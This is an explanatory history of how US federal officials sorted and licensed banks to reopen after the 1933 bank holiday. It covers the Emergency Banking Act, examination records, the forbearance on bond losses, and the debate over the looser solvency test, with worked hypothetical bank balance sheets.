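# How US banks were screened and licensed to reopen after the 1933 bank holiday

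## The closed banks and the law for reopening them

The US bank holiday, a government-ordered closure of every bank in the country, began on Monday 6 March 1933, two days after Franklin D. Roosevelt became president. Thousands of banks had failed in the previous three years. For a week Americans could not withdraw, deposit or transfer money at a bank, while officials in Washington, in the states and at the twelve regional Federal Reserve Banks (the Reserve Banks) began deciding which banks could reopen. From 13 March a bank needed a written licence to resume ordinary business. A bank still waiting for its licence was an unlicensed bank, even if it later received one.

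Most histories attribute the holiday's success to Roosevelt's gift for restoring public confidence. Conti-Brown and Vanatta (2021), in *The Logic and Legitimacy of Bank Supervision*, object that these accounts almost entirely omit what happened while the banks were shut. They argue that Roosevelt's assurances about the reopened banks were credible because government supervisors had kept other banks closed. If they are right, the holiday's success depended heavily on how supervisors decided which banks could reopen.

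### Solvent banks, liquid banks and runs

A bank takes in deposits and uses most of the money to make loans and buy bonds. Its balance sheet lists what it owns (its assets) and what it owes (its liabilities). The difference between them is the bank's capital, which belongs to its shareholders. The Federal Reserve Board's *Member Bank Call Report* (1933), dated three days before the holiday began, gives the combined balance sheet at the end of 1932 for the 6,816 banks in the Federal Reserve System, the country's central bank.

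| What the banks owned | $ billion | What the banks owed | $ billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loans | 15.20 | Demand deposits | 13.39 |
| US government securities | 6.54 | Time deposits | 10.55 |
| Other securities | 5.73 | Other deposits, mainly from other banks | 4.80 |
| Cash in vaults | 0.42 | Borrowings and other debts | 2.11 |
| Balances at Reserve Banks | 2.51 | Shareholders' capital and reserves | 5.41 |
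| Balances at other US banks | 2.42 | | |
| Buildings and everything else | 3.44 | | |
| Total | 36.26 | Total | 36.26 |

A bank is solvent if its assets are worth more than it owes to depositors and other creditors. On these figures the member banks as a group were solvent. Their capital was about 15 per cent of their assets, so they could have lost about 15 cents on every dollar of assets before depositors stood to lose anything. But the figures are based on the values in the banks' own books, and because they are totals, they don't show how many banks were weak. After three years of depression, nobody could be sure how much a farm mortgage or a loan secured on shares would eventually bring in. Whether some banks were solvent depended on how generously an examiner valued their loans.

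Liquidity is a separate matter. A liquid bank has enough cash, or assets it can quickly turn into cash, to meet withdrawals. For each dollar of deposits, the member banks had about 1.5 cents in their vaults and another 9 cents at the Reserve Banks, much of which the law required them to keep there. To raise more cash, they could sell bonds or borrow from a Reserve Bank. The Reserve Banks ordinarily lent only against certain kinds of assets. Government securities qualified, but only about $2.2 billion of the members' $15.2 billion in loans did.

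A bank might hold $10 in cash, $20 in bonds and $70 in loans to local businesses, and owe its depositors $85. It is solvent, with $15 in capital. If depositors withdraw $30, it can pay them with its cash and the proceeds from selling its bonds. If they withdraw $40, it must raise the last $10 by selling loans that will not fall due for years. If buyers offer only half the face value because the sale is rushed, the bank must sell $20 of loans to raise $10, and it loses two-thirds of its capital. Another $5 of withdrawals wipes out the rest. A run can therefore make a solvent bank insolvent even if no borrower defaults.

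Depositors had good reason to start such a run even when they trusted their bank. In 1933 there was no federal deposit insurance. A bank paid depositors in full, in order of arrival, until its money ran out, so anyone who expected others to withdraw did best to get there first. Trouble also spread between banks. Member banks kept $2.4 billion with other US banks and could draw on it only while those banks stayed open, and a country bank facing withdrawals would withdraw its own balance from Chicago or New York.

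### Three kinds of bank and their supervisors

No single authority oversaw all American banks. A national bank had a federal charter, had to belong to the Federal Reserve, and answered to the Comptroller of the Currency, the Treasury official who chartered and examined national banks and could close them. A state member bank had a state charter but had chosen to join the Federal Reserve, so it dealt with both its state's banking authority and its Reserve Bank. A nonmember bank had a state charter, did not belong to the Federal Reserve, and was supervised only by its state.

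At the end of 1932 there were 6,011 national banks, 805 state member banks and 10,986 nonmember banks, according to three series in FRED, the statistical database of the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis: *End-of-Year Number of National Banks*, *Number of State Member Banks in the United States* and *Total Nonmember Banks in the United States*. By March the number of national banks had fallen to 5,938, according to *Recollections of the Banking Crisis in 1933* (1969), the memoir of Awalt, Acting Comptroller at the time.

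Roughly three banks in five were supervised only by a state, and each state had its own banking law and examiners. There was no common standard for how much capital a bank needed or how an examiner should value a doubtful loan. Nonmember banks failed at a higher rate than member banks. By Awalt's count, 2,290 banks failed in 1931, and 1,772 of them, or 77 per cent, were nonmembers, though nonmembers made up about 64 per cent of all banks at the start of the year. Emergency powers also differed. When states began limiting withdrawals in February 1933, Congress had to pass a special resolution so that the Comptroller could limit them at national banks, as state officials already could at state banks.

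The work of March 1933 fell to a small group, drawn from both the outgoing and the incoming administrations:

- Ogden Mills, Secretary of the Treasury until 4 March, stayed on unofficially for several days and dictated the first plan for reopening the banks.
- William Woodin succeeded Mills at the Treasury and had the final say on licences for all member banks.
- Francis Gloyd Awalt, a lawyer who had been at the Treasury since 1920, became Acting Comptroller in September 1932. The sorting of the national banks was largely his job.
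- Arthur Ballantine, Under Secretary of the Treasury under Mills, also stayed. He helped draft the emergency law and wrote many of the rules that kept food and other essentials moving while the banks were shut.
- Eugene Meyer was Governor of the Federal Reserve Board, the body in Washington that oversees the Reserve Banks.
- Jesse Jones was a director, and later chairman, of the Reconstruction Finance Corporation (RFC), the federal lender that went on to buy shares in thousands of banks.

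Awalt's memoir is the fullest inside account of the sorting, but it needs some care because he wrote it in 1958, twenty-five years after the events, and had his own decisions to defend. He also gets some details wrong. For example, he says Roosevelt signed the order that closed the banks late on the night of 6 March, but the order is marked 1 a.m. that day.

### From Detroit to the reopenings

The chain of closures that ended in the national holiday started in Detroit. In the two and a half years to February 1933, depositors withdrew about $250 million from the First National Bank of Detroit. Awalt recalls that the bank turned practically all its liquid assets into cash to pay them. A smaller institution, the Union Guardian Trust Company, was in worse condition. It owed depositors about $20.5 million and the RFC $15 million, and had already pledged most of its assets for the RFC loan. Its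 remaining assets would support a further loan of at most $5 million.

The RFC was willing to lend more as part of a wider rescue, but the plan required the Ford Motor Company to let other creditors be paid ahead of its own $7.5 million deposit. On 13 February Ballantine and the Secretary of Commerce, Roy Chapin, met Henry Ford to ask him to agree. Ford refused and said that if the trust company did not open the next morning, he would withdraw $25 million from the First National. Ford's grandson later disputed Awalt's figures for the Ford deposits. Awalt concluded that he could not let Detroit's two large national banks open, because Ford would have collected in full at the expense of everyone paid after him. In the early hours of 14 February the governor of Michigan closed every bank in the state.

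At the meetings in Washington that day, some officials had suggested the remedy used in the panic of 1907, when banks settled debts among themselves with certificates issued by their local clearing houses, the associations through which banks exchange cheques. Awalt thought this was a poor comparison because the problem in 1907 had been a shortage of money, whereas in 1933 there was real doubt about what the banks' assets were worth. Certificates could tide over a bank that was short of cash but couldn't help an insolvent one, and in Detroit it was hard to tell which banks were insolvent.

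The closures then spread. The dates below come mainly from the Federal Reserve Board's *Federal Reserve Bulletin* for March 1933 and *Documents and Statements Pertaining to the Banking Emergency* (1933), a government collection of the official papers.

- 14 February: Michigan's governor declared a bank holiday of eight days, which the state later extended.
- 25 February: Maryland closed its banks, and many other states followed within days.
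- 4 March: New York, Illinois, Massachusetts, New Jersey and Pennsylvania declared holidays, and the Reserve Banks did not open. Roosevelt took office. Mills sent Woodin an outline for reopening the banks in stages.
- 6 March: at 1 a.m. Roosevelt proclaimed a national bank holiday, to run through 9 March.
- 9 March: Congress passed the Emergency Banking Act, and Roosevelt extended the holiday until further notice.
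- 10 March: Roosevelt ordered member banks to apply to the Treasury for licences, through their Reserve Banks, and left nonmember banks to the state authorities.
- 12 March: Roosevelt explained the reopening to the public by radio.
- 13 to 15 March: licensed banks reopened over three days, starting with the cities that had a Reserve Bank.

By 4 March, according to Jabaily's *Bank Holiday of 1933*, banks in thirty-seven states had shut completely or were limiting withdrawals. The Federal Reserve Board wrote at the time of "almost all the States". The national holiday applied to every bank, so the closure of one could no longer lead depositors to withdraw money from another. By 15 March, on Jabaily's figures, banks with 90 per cent of the country's banking resources had reopened.

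### The Emergency Banking Act

The Act has five titles, and most of the later steps depended on them. Title I confirmed what the President had already done and barred member banks from any business except as the Secretary of the Treasury allowed, with the President's approval. This restriction was the legal basis for licensing member banks. Title II let the Comptroller put a conservator in charge of a closed national bank and made it easier to reorganise one, which gave banks that could not reopen at once a way to reopen later. Title III allowed national banks to issue preferred stock, which pays a fixed dividend before ordinary shareholders receive theirs. It also allowed the RFC to buy such stock in national and state banks, so that the government could supply capital where private investors would not. Title IV let the Reserve Banks issue a new emergency currency and, in exceptional circumstances,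 lend to a member bank against any asset they found satisfactory. A reopened bank whose loans were sound but slow to be repaid could therefore still pay its depositors. Title V provided $2 million to carry out the Act.

Congress passed the bill in a single day. Greene notes in *Emergency Banking Act of 1933* that many members voted without a chance to read it. Large parts of it had been drafted before the emergency. Awalt and Walter Wyatt, the Federal Reserve Board's lawyer, had written what became Title II some months earlier, because a small minority of creditors or shareholders often blocked the rescue of a closed bank. Under the new rule, consent from creditors holding 75 per cent of a national bank's debts, or from owners of two-thirds of its stock, or both where a plan affected both, would bind the rest once the Comptroller had approved the plan. Awalt also had an early draft of the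 preferred-stock title in his safe, though it did not include the RFC's role.

Awalt was the only witness before the Senate's banking committee that afternoon. The question he remembered best was how many national banks he could open with the new law and how many without it. He answered about 5,300 with it and 2,600 without. By these estimates, made before anyone had issued a licence, some 2,700 banks, nearly half of all national banks, could reopen only with the help the Act made available.

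The Act did not specify which banks those should be. The text in the U.S. Congress' *Public Laws of the Seventy-Third Congress of the United States of America* (1933) has no clause providing for banks to reopen once examiners had found them financially secure. Greene describes the Act that way, which is a fair account of what officials intended. Section 4 leaves the matter to whatever rules the Secretary of the Treasury might prescribe. Title II comes closest to a test, allowing the Comptroller to take a bank out of conservatorship if he judges that doing so is safe and in the public interest. The Act sets no minimum for capital or cash and no rule for valuing loans. Roosevelt's message to Congress that morning had asked for power to reopen "sound" banks without defining the word. That left the Treasury to define it for member banks, and Mills and Awalt had started work on a definition there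 five days before the Act passed.

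## What examiners already knew about each bank

In normal times the Comptroller's examiners visited each of the 5,938 national banks about twice a year, or some 230 visits a week. At that pace, examiners sent out on the first morning of the holiday would have visited about one national bank in twenty-five before the reopenings began on 13 March. Officials therefore sorted the banks almost entirely by using reports of earlier examinations, the banks' sworn statements, and years of letters between the banks and the Comptroller's office.

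### An ordinary examination

The National Bank Act of 1864 required two examinations a year but allowed the Comptroller to stretch this to three in two years, according to a history by the FDIC, the agency that has insured bank deposits since 1934. An examiner counted the cash, checked the books against the notes and securities in the vault, and then went through the loans. Most needed no comment. The rest went into three classes:

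- **Slow:** the borrower would probably repay in full, but not soon or not on the agreed date.
- **Doubtful:** some loss was likely, though the examiner could not yet say how much.
- **Loss:** the bank would not get the money back and should write it off.

Slow loans mainly affected a bank's liquidity, and losses mainly affected its solvency. For example, a bank might have $100 of assets and $15 of capital, and its examiner might list $20 of loans as slow, $6 as doubtful and $4 as loss. Writing off the losses leaves $11 of capital. If the doubtful loans are also worthless, $5 remains. The bank is still solvent, but its $20 of slow loans will not produce cash in time to meet a run.

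The examiner sent the report to the district's chief examiner, who reviewed it and passed it to Washington. There the Comptroller's staff read it and wrote to the bank about what it should correct. For state member banks, the Reserve Banks either made their own examinations or analysed reports by state examiners.

Between examinations, officials relied on call reports, the sworn statements of assets and liabilities that banks submitted when the Comptroller called for them. The law required at least three calls a year. According to TIME's *Business* column, calls came regularly at the end of each quarter until 1931, but after that "every call became a banking nightmare", and in 1933 the Comptroller issued none until 30 June. The newest sworn figures during the holiday were therefore from the end of 1932, more than two months earlier, and they gave only book values.

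Even so, such statements contained useful warnings. In *Failing Banks*, Correia, Luck and Verner (2025) assembled data on most American commercial banks from 1863 to 2024 and found that simple measures from published accounts predict failure well. Before failing, banks had rising losses, shrinking capital and a growing dependence on expensive borrowed money. But the economists already knew which banks had failed. Ranking banks from weakest to strongest also does not show where insolvency begins, which the Treasury had to decide in March 1933.

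### Why criticism did not correct weak banks

Conti-Brown and Vanatta argue that federal supervisors identified the troubled banks during the crises of the early 1930s but could not act to close them. Part of the difficulty predated the Depression. If a bank ignored an examiner's criticism of a loan and a stern letter from the Comptroller, the only real penalty left was to close it. The two historians describe this as "There is no punishment but death" in their book *Private Finance, Public Power*, as quoted in a Cato Institute review (2026).

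That penalty hurt depositors as well as the managers who deserved it, and it could start runs on other banks, so supervisors hesitated to use it and kept writing letters. For example, Conti-Brown and Vanatta cite a file of the Comptroller's correspondence with the First National Bank of Canton, Pennsylvania, from May 1904 to October 1918, about excessive loans, losses and overdue accounts.

The National Bank of Kentucky, in Louisville, was much larger. Judge Simons (1936), in *Atherton v. Anderson*, described it as the largest bank in the South, with resources of over $52 million and more country banks as customers than all the other Louisville banks combined. On paper, it had strong controls. A committee had to approve every loan of $5,000 or more, outside accountants audited the books each year, and the bank's own auditor could inspect any department at will. The directors closed the bank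 on 16 November 1930, after a run. Rumours linking it to Caldwell & Company, a failing Nashville investment house, had sped up the withdrawals.

The receiver, the official who took over the failed bank to pay its creditors, then sued the directors. A court-appointed master heard more than a hundred witnesses and found that the president, James Brown, with the cashier's help, had systematically hidden the Comptroller's letters and the examiners' reports from the directors who were not officers. The documents would have shown these directors what was wrong with the bank's loans and investments. The master found that Brown hid them so he could take substantial sums from the bank and otherwise profit at its expense.

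Some of the bank's dealings were hard to defend. It took over a bankrupt wagon manufacturer that owed it about $500,000, hoping to sell the business as a going concern. When no buyer appeared, it covered the company's losses for years. The bank also lent against shares in a holding company that owned a large part of the bank itself, so its own stock partly secured those loans. If the bank failed, that security would lose its value when the bank needed it.

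In *Anderson v. Akers*, Judge Tuttle (1934) recorded that the master put the damages owed by Brown and the other officers at $6.48 million, more than the bank's entire $6 million of capital stock and surplus. Despite the concealment, the Sixth Circuit in *Atherton v. Anderson* (1938) rejected the directors' plea that they had not known what was going on.

The receivership record in *National Bank of Kentucky (Louisville, KY)*, an entry in an online database of bank failures, classes 56 per cent of the assets as good, 28.9 per cent as doubtful and 15.1 per cent as worthless. The bank's capital had been under 12 per cent of its resources, so the worthless assets alone were probably enough to wipe out that capital. Depositors eventually recovered 77 per cent of their money. Examiners had seen the bank's problems and the Comptroller had written letters about them, but the man causing the problems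 was the one who opened the letters.

The Federal Reserve had begun to study such records systematically before the holiday. The Federal Reserve Board's *225 Bank Suspensions* collects case histories of closed banks, drawn from examiners' reports. The library catalogue dates it to about 1932, though Conti-Brown and Vanatta found that the final version was finished in 1933. The files held enough detail for staff to write these histories. Because the collection covers only closed banks, it cannot show how many banks received the same criticisms and survived, and officials had to tell those two groups apart in March 1933.

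Modern supervisors have more options than their predecessors did between sending a bank a letter and closing it. *Supervising Failing Banks* (Correia, Luck and Verner, 2025) finds that supervisors accurately anticipate most failures, and that they take formal enforcement action against troubled banks and make them recognise losses before closing them. In the early 1930s, by contrast, federal policy let banks avoid recognising some of their losses.

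### Generous rules for falling bonds

Forbearance is a supervisor's choice to leave a known weakness unpunished or to value assets generously. Comptrollers had used it in panics since the late nineteenth century, hoping that weak banks would recover given time. In 1931 the main problem was falling bond prices. Banks held billions of dollars' worth of bonds issued by railways, power companies and foreign governments. Banks short of cash were selling bonds into a market with few buyers, which pushed prices down further and reduced the value of other banks' holdings.

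The Comptroller, John Pole, relaxed the rules on bond losses in two steps. Letters circulated by the Federal Reserve Board's secretary in *Depreciation on Securities Held by State Member Banks* (Morrill, 1932) describe both. Some months before the end of 1931, Pole adopted a plan under which examiners ignored any fall in the price of bonds rated B3 or better. For lower-rated bonds, they entered a quarter of the fall as loss and three-quarters as doubtful. If the issuer had defaulted, they entered the whole fall as loss. On 18 December 1931, Pole ordered examiners to count a fall in price as a loss only if the bond was in default.

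An invented bank with $100,000 of capital shows how much the choice of rule mattered.

| Bonds held | Value in the books | Market value | Fall | Loss under the earlier plan | Loss under the December order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rated B3 or better | $200,000 | $160,000 | $40,000 | $0 | $0 |
| Rated below B3, still paying | $100,000 | $60,000 | $40,000 | $10,000 | $0 |
| In default | $40,000 | $10,000 | $30,000 | $30,000 | $30,000 |
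| Total | $340,000 | $230,000 | $110,000 | $40,000 | $30,000 |

At market prices this bank is insolvent by $10,000. Under the earlier plan it has $60,000 of capital left, with another $30,000 of bond losses marked as doubtful. Under the December order it has $70,000 of capital and no doubtful bonds.

The Federal Reserve Board adopted much the same rule for state member banks in January 1932, except that it also counted falls in the price of shares as losses. But it wanted the Reserve Banks to keep pressing banks by listing the full fall in the value of each bank's securities, grouped by rating, and taking all of it into account in negotiations. If the fall nearly wiped out a bank's surplus and undivided profits (the part of its capital built up from past earnings), they were to urge it to postpone dividends. They were also to keep "a helpful and tolerant attitude" and avoid damaging the morale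 of the bank's officers.

A 1931 letter, reprinted in Credit Writedowns' *Herbert Hoover* (2011), says that many banks faced insolvency because their bonds, and in some districts their real estate loans, had lost so much value. These rules hid that danger. The writer expected a proposed federal lending corporation to help solvent banks that were short of cash, but to do little for banks facing insolvency.

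The case for forbearance was that strict use of market prices would have forced supervisors to close such banks, or find them new capital, because of prices that panic selling had helped to set. A bond that keeps paying interest and is repaid at maturity causes its owner no loss, however low its price falls in between. But low prices were sometimes accurate. In *Second Natl Bank v. Commissioner* (1935), the Board of Tax Appeals considered bonds on which an examiner had made a bank write off 25 per cent of the fall in 1931, as the earlier plan required. The Board saw no evidence from 1931 that the issuers would fail to pay, but some of them defaulted in 1932. An insolvent bank that stays open can also keep losing money, which leaves less for its depositors when it closes. The Cato Institute's reviewer makes this objection to Hoover's policy, which the book sums up as an instruction to the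 Comptroller not to "rock the boat".

The orders also complicate Milton Friedman and Anna Schwartz's well-known argument, in their monetary history of the United States, that falling bond prices contributed to bank failures partly because examiners marked down banks' capital. Conti-Brown and Vanatta reject this for the period of forbearance, since federal examiners had orders to overlook most of the fall. Friedman and Schwartz's argument may still hold for state banks, which were under different rules and accounted for most of the failures of 1931.

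Alfred Leyburn, a chief national bank examiner who had reported on the Detroit banks, later told a Senate committee that banks throughout the country had received lenient treatment, and he blamed the White House and the Treasury. The Detroit banks had collapsed by then, which gave him reason to blame his superiors, but the wording of Pole's order supports his claim of leniency.

### The files in March 1933

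Pole's December order changed what counted as a loss, but examiners were still to rate and price bonds as before. Their reports therefore still included market values, and in March 1933 the Treasury could apply any valuation rule it chose to a national bank's bonds without sending anyone back to the bank. A loan such as a mortgage on an Iowa farm was harder to revalue because it had no quoted price. A reviewer in Washington who suspected that an examiner had been generous had little to check the appraisal against except earlier reports and the Comptroller's letters to the bank.

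The files were also out of date. If examiners spaced their visits evenly, the latest report on a typical national bank was about three months old, and some were six months old or more. A bank's loans usually change little in that time, but its cash can run out in a week. In February and early March, depositors had withdrawn money across much of the country, and banks had sold or pledged their best assets to pay them, as the First National in Detroit had done. A bank that looked liquid in an autumn report might have had little left to sell by March. The Reserve Banks could correct for some of this because they knew how much each member bank had borrowed from them and how much it still had on deposit with them.

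Senior officials could misread the records too. Bank failures levelled off in the autumn of 1932, and Pole told Hoover that conditions had improved enough for him to resign. After the November election, Pole's successor, Awalt, thought conditions were getting worse and asked Senator Pat Harrison to warn Roosevelt.

Federal officials had no comparable set of files for nonmember banks. State banking authorities held the existing examination reports, and they disagreed about how to value bonds. In December 1931 F. M. Bailey of the Minneapolis Reserve Bank, who had tried to follow the Comptroller's bond rules at state member banks, complained in a letter that he could find "no two Superintendents in agreement" on the subject. The same bond might count as a loss in one state and at full value in another. Awalt's annual report for 1932 listed lax state regulation among the causes of the bank failures.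 He was not a neutral judge of the states, but Bailey's letter suggests that officials in Washington would have struggled to compare the nearly 11,000 nonmember banks even if they had every state's reports.

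## Choosing the test and sorting banks into three classes

Examination reports were several months old and there was no time to write new ones, so officials needed a rule they could apply to a bank from its file. They worked out a first version on the morning of Saturday 4 March, before Roosevelt took the oath. Ogden Mills, the outgoing Secretary of the Treasury, called a meeting in his office with Awalt, Arthur Ballantine, James Douglas (an Assistant Secretary of the Treasury), Parker Gilbert (a partner in the bank J. P. Morgan) and Emanuel Goldenweiser of the Federal Reserve Board's staff. They wanted to know which banks could open quickly enough for the country to function, and how to keep those banks open once customers could withdraw money again.

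### Mills's outline

The group divided the banks into three classes:

- **Class A:** liquid banks that could reopen at once and meet all demands made on them.
- **Class B:** banks that needed support of some kind first.
- **Class C:** banks that would not open at all, or only after a reorganisation.

Awalt estimated that about 2,200 of the 5,938 national banks, or 37 per cent, belonged in Class A. He later thought this rough figure was about 400 too low. The group had no reliable knowledge of the state banks and assumed that a smaller share of them would qualify.

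That afternoon Mills dictated an outline with Awalt and Goldenweiser present. He sent it to William Woodin, his successor, at the Carlton Hotel, with a covering letter in which he called it sketchy. The outline proposed closing every bank by national proclamation, so that all started from the same position. The Class A banks would then open as early as possible, with enough currency to pay anyone who asked. After a short interval, in which the public would learn by experience that these banks could pay, the Class B banks would follow "on a sound basis". Some would need new capital, which the government would supply by buying preferred stock if private investors would not. Others might have to scale down their deposits, meaning that customers would accept less than the bank owed them.

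The order of reopening mattered because a successful first wave would build public confidence for the Class B openings, as Dighe explains in *Saving Private Capitalism* (2011). A run on a Class A bank in the first few days would have damaged that confidence, which was a good reason to define Class A strictly.

The boundary between Class B and Class C was less clear. Scaling down deposits is a kind of reorganisation, yet Mills listed it among the remedies for Class B. Later accounts also divide the classes differently. *Signals and Stigmas from Banking Interventions* (Jaremski, Richardson and Vossmeyer, 2023) puts banks that could reopen after reorganisation in the middle category and only banks that would never reopen in the last. Awalt's Class C included both groups.

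On 5 March Woodin and Roosevelt brought several leading bankers into the discussions, but the participants agreed only on the need for a national holiday. Shortly after noon the next day, Mills asked Awalt whether the talks were making progress. Awalt said no, and Mills, who agreed, took a few people into his office to write something definite.

The main problem there was how the opened banks would get enough cash. Mills first suggested scrip, a temporary paper substitute for money. Goldenweiser pointed out that the Reserve Banks already had the machinery to issue currency. His suggestion grew into a plan for banks to borrow on anything they owned from the Reserve Banks, which would issue new notes against the loans. Congress put this into Title IV of the Emergency Banking Act three days later.

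By then the group was describing Class A as banks that were, or could be made, "one hundred per cent liquid" on the basis of their assets. This test was already slightly easier to meet than the 4 March wording, because a bank could count money it would raise on its assets as well as money it had. Awalt recalls a conservative estimate that about 2,500 national banks and 2,500 state banks would pass. The group had a definite plan by 2.30 a.m. on 7 March.

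### Twelve telegrams and a map

So far the numbers had all been estimates made in Washington. In the early hours of 8 March, Awalt telegraphed the twelve chief national bank examiners and asked each to wire back a list of every national bank in his district, divided into groups, before six that evening. Districts had about 500 national banks on average, so a chief examiner working alone for twelve hours would have had less than a minute and a half for each.

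Many banks probably needed no longer than that, because the chief examiners had been reading reports on them twice a year. A well-run bank with many government bonds was easy to classify, and so was one that had been losing money since 1930. Banks near the boundary between two classes were harder, and because the work was done so quickly, a chief examiner's existing opinion of a bank mattered a great deal.

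The replies came in throughout the day. Awalt had asked several lawyers with banking experience to come to Washington and help. One of them, J. P. Dreibelbis, spent the night of 8 March marking the banks' locations with coloured pins on a map of the United States borrowed from the Federal Reserve Board. If the sound banks had all been in a few cities, people in large areas would have had no way to cash a cheque or pay wages. The planners had thought about this on 6 March, when they suggested that the Reserve Banks might lend directly to the public where no bank could open.

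On the morning of 9 March the map went to the White House, where Roosevelt thought it was great. According to Awalt, the pins were fairly well spread but too few. If only those banks opened, the country "would still be paralyzed".

That afternoon he told the Senate's banking committee that he estimated 2,600 national banks could reopen without the new law and about 5,300 with it. Dighe agrees on the first figure but gives the second as 5,000, and Awalt may have misremembered it.

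| Date | National banks able to open | Share of all 5,938 | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 March | 2,200 | 37% | Liquid enough to meet all demands |
| 6 March | 2,500 | 42% | Fully liquid, or able to become so on the basis of their assets |
| 9 March | 2,600 | 44% | Able to open without the new law |
| 9 March | 5,300 (Awalt) or 5,000 (Dighe) | 89% or 84% | Able to open with the new law |

The first three figures are close, which suggests that the examiners' lists broadly confirmed Awalt's 4 March guess. The last is about twice as high only because it is based on banks receiving the lending and capital that the new law allowed. On either version of the figure, Awalt expected several hundred national banks to stay shut even with this help.

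### The looser test

After Congress passed the Act, officials broadened the test. Awalt writes that they felt able to go beyond Mills's Class A and generally include banks "which were not insolvent" and which had assets they could borrow against at a Reserve Bank. By then, Mills had left the discussions, having told Awalt that he knew the new administration did not want him there.

The new wording replaced a question about liquidity with one about solvency, and left the supply of cash to the Reserve Banks.

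The change also meant that many weak banks would reopen before they got new capital. Under Mills's outline, a bank short of capital belonged in Class B and would get the capital before it opened. Awalt says that officials now expected to put the capital in later, so a bank could open on Monday as sound while the people who had licensed it were already planning to strengthen it.

The Federal Reserve Board's records fit this account. The *Index* (1933) to its minutes has an entry for 8 March on a programme for opening sound banks, and another for 9 March on having the Reserve Banks submit lists of "solvent" state member banks. On 10 March Woodin brought the Board a draft statement on the reopening plan. According to Awalt, officials still did not know then which banks would open.

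Whether a bank is solvent depends on how the reviewer values its assets. Woodin told the Reserve Banks to judge banks as going institutions, "on fair appraisals not on liquidating basis". The liquidating value is what a receiver would raise by selling everything promptly. A going bank can usually expect more, because it can wait for repayment. Officials in Washington sent the Reserve Banks' first lists back to be revised, because a list based on liquidation values would have kept shut many of the banks that the Act was meant to help.

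The instruction, like the Act, gave no figures. Pole's order of December 1931 had let examiners ignore falling prices on bonds that were still paying. A reviewer used to that rule could easily read "fair appraisals" the same way, while one who distrusted it could use lower values and still claim to be following Woodin.

The reviewers also had very little time. In Philadelphia, the head of the Reserve Bank, George Norris, had some 800 examination reports to read and act on over a weekend. According to the historian Robert Fuller, whom Dighe cites, Norris instead met the president of the Philadelphia National Bank, and the two men listed the banks in the area that they thought were sound. A leading local banker probably knew which nearby banks were in trouble, but he also competed with some of them for deposits, and a personal judgement left no calculation that anyone could check.

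### One bank under both tests

A hypothetical bank shows the effect of changing the test. It owes depositors $900,000 and has $100,000 of capital on its books. It holds $100,000 in cash, $600,000 of loans on which its examiner expects to lose $40,000, and bonds that cost $300,000 and would now sell for $220,000. None of the bonds is in default.

| | Bonds at cost | Bonds at market price |
|---|---|---|
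| Cash | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Bonds | $300,000 | $220,000 |
| Loans, less expected losses | $560,000 | $560,000 |
| Total assets | $960,000 | $880,000 |
| Deposits | $900,000 | $900,000 |
| Capital remaining | $60,000 | −$20,000 |

The bank fails the test of 4 March. Its cash and the proceeds from selling all its bonds would total $320,000, or about 36 cents for each dollar of deposits. It also fails the slightly easier version of 6 March. Even if a Reserve Bank lent the full $560,000 that the bank's loans should eventually bring in, the bank could raise only $880,000 to cover deposits of $900,000.

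The bank passes the later test if the reviewer values its bonds at cost, because it then has $60,000 of capital, which makes it solvent, and it has bonds and loans to offer a Reserve Bank as security. It would fail on a liquidating basis, because a receiver who had to sell the loans quickly, for perhaps four-fifths of what they should bring in, would end up $132,000 short.

The two parts of the later test depended on each other. Suppose depositors withdraw $300,000, a third of their deposits, after the bank reopens. The bank pays out its $100,000 in cash and needs another $200,000. If it raises the money by selling bonds, it must sell bonds that cost it about $273,000, and the $73,000 loss is more than its remaining capital. If it borrows the $200,000 from a Reserve Bank, it keeps the bonds and takes no loss. The bank is therefore solvent, with its bonds valued at cost, only as long as somebody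 will lend to it.

Fairly small differences of opinion can also change the result. The bank can cover its deposits if its bonds are really worth at least $240,000, or 80 per cent of their cost. Their market price is 73 per cent of cost. Even if the bonds are worth all that the bank paid for them, the bank is insolvent if the examiner has underestimated the loan losses by more than $60,000.

### Was the looser test too generous?

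The practical argument for a less strict test was that fewer than half of the national banks could pass a strict test of liquidity, and they could not do the work of the rest. A strict test would also have kept many banks closed whose assets were good but slow to turn into cash. Their customers would have gone without their money because of a currency shortage that the Reserve Banks now had the power to relieve.

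The case for forbearance in 1931 was that panic selling had pushed prices too low. That case was stronger in 1933 because the reopening might end the panic. If depositors stayed calm, banks would stop dumping bonds and prices would probably recover, but if depositors panicked again, even careful appraisals would turn out too high. In a passage that Dighe quotes, Raymond Moley, the Roosevelt adviser who worked with Woodin that week, describes the sorting as quick value judgements "almost in the nature of speculation", since nobody knew how far confidence would return.

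A recovery in prices would help a bank whose bonds had lost value because of forced selling, but not one whose borrowers were never going to repay. A generous valuation treats both kinds of bank alike. An insolvent bank that reopens can pay the first depositors who leave at the expense of the rest, which Awalt had refused to allow in Detroit because it was unfair. If a Reserve Bank lends to it and takes the best assets as security, the remaining depositors are even worse off. The government's promise to cover the Reserve Banks' losses on such lending also moved some of the risk to taxpayers.

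The looser test was also hard to reconcile with what Roosevelt told the public. On Saturday 11 March he read a draft of his radio address to Woodin, Awalt and Adolph Miller, a member of the Federal Reserve Board. Woodin and Miller praised it. Awalt called it a fine speech but pointed out that it promised to open only sound banks, and that in the hurry there might be some exceptions. Roosevelt replied firmly that they were going to open only sound banks, and Awalt said no more.

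Awalt attributed the likely exceptions to haste. But a more careful review would still have left a gap between the promise and the test, because banks that officials expected to need new capital could pass the test. Whether such a bank was "sound" depended on whether the word described its condition on the day it opened or after the government had helped it.

The Federal Reserve Board's *Minutes* (1933) record that, at a meeting with the RFC on 20 April, one speaker said a number of banks had received licences they should not have had. Some of these banks were losing deposits, and the speaker expected that some would need to issue preferred stock and get substantial help from the Reserve Banks and the RFC. Awalt had planned to add capital afterwards, so the need for it did not in itself show that the sorting had gone wrong. The loss of deposits was more worrying because it meant that some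 customers had lost confidence in these banks.

Once the first rush was over, Awalt wrote to Woodin that they should be "very rigid" from then on, both in their examinations and in what they required of banks. This was sensible when there was more time and less danger of a general panic, but it was hard on banks that had missed the first round, which could now face stricter treatment than similar banks that had opened in March.

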